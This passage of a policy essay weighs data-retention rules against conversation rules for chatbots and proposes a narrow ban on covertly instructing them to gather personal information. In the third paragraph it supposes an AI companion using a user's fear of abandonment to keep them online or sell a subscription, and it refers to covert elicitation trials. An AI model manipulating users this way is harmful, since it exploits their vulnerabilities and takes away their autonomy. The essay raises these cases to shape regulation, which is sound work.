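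In 2023 the FTC required BetterHelp, an online counselling service, to pay $7.8 million for sharing customers' data with Facebook and other companies for advertising after promising to keep it private. The FTC did not have to show that the service's questions were too personal. Counsellors need to ask personal questions, and a rule that discouraged such questions could have hurt the customers it was meant to protect.

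Rules on conversation could do similar damage to chatbots. A company worried about fines might train its model to change the subject whenever someone sounded unhappy. In the United States, such rules might also be challenged as restrictions on speech. The law is unsettled. In May 2025, at an early stage of a case against Character.AI, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold that the chatbot's output was protected speech.

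But data rules can't prevent harm that occurs before the conversation ends. Suppose a user reveals a fear of being abandoned, and an AI companion uses that fear to keep them from logging off or to sell them a subscription. The manipulation would still have worked even if the company deleted the transcript a minute later. Moon's finding on consumer behaviour also suggests this, and the user loses autonomy whether or not the company stores the data.

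Data rules also do little to stop people who intend to break them, such as fraudsters, who will ignore a retention limit. Fraudsters would ignore a rule about conversation too, but such a rule could apply to the company that develops the model, which could train it to refuse covert instructions to collect information. Someone could still run an openly available model and remove its safeguards, but large-scale elicitation would be harder for people who depend on a commercial service.

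The two approaches overlap more than the dispute suggests, because the conversation is how a company collects the disclosure. Data minimisation already limits what the company may collect, at least in principle. The strongest examples of harmful conversation usually involve a hidden purpose or a false promise, and a regulator can identify either without judging how warm the chatbot is.

Strict rules on data seem justified whatever the size of the elicitation effect, since the logs show that people tell chatbots a great deal anyway. For conversation, the best-supported rule is narrow and would bar a company from instructing a chatbot to gather personal information for a purpose the company hides from the user, or letting it promise confidentiality the company doesn't provide. The covert trials give good evidence that such instructions work, and a regulator could look for them in the system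 prompt.

This rule would not cover a model that asks too much because of its training rather than anyone's instructions. Banning that behavior would be premature, because nobody knows how much ordinary chatbots draw out beyond what users would have said anyway. Legislators could instead require large developers to measure this excess disclosure and publish the results, which would at least show whether a stricter rule was needed.

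The narrow rule would still allow a careers chatbot to ask the user with multiple sclerosis whether something specific had changed. The same question would be illegal if an insurer had paid for the chatbot and wanted to know who was ill.
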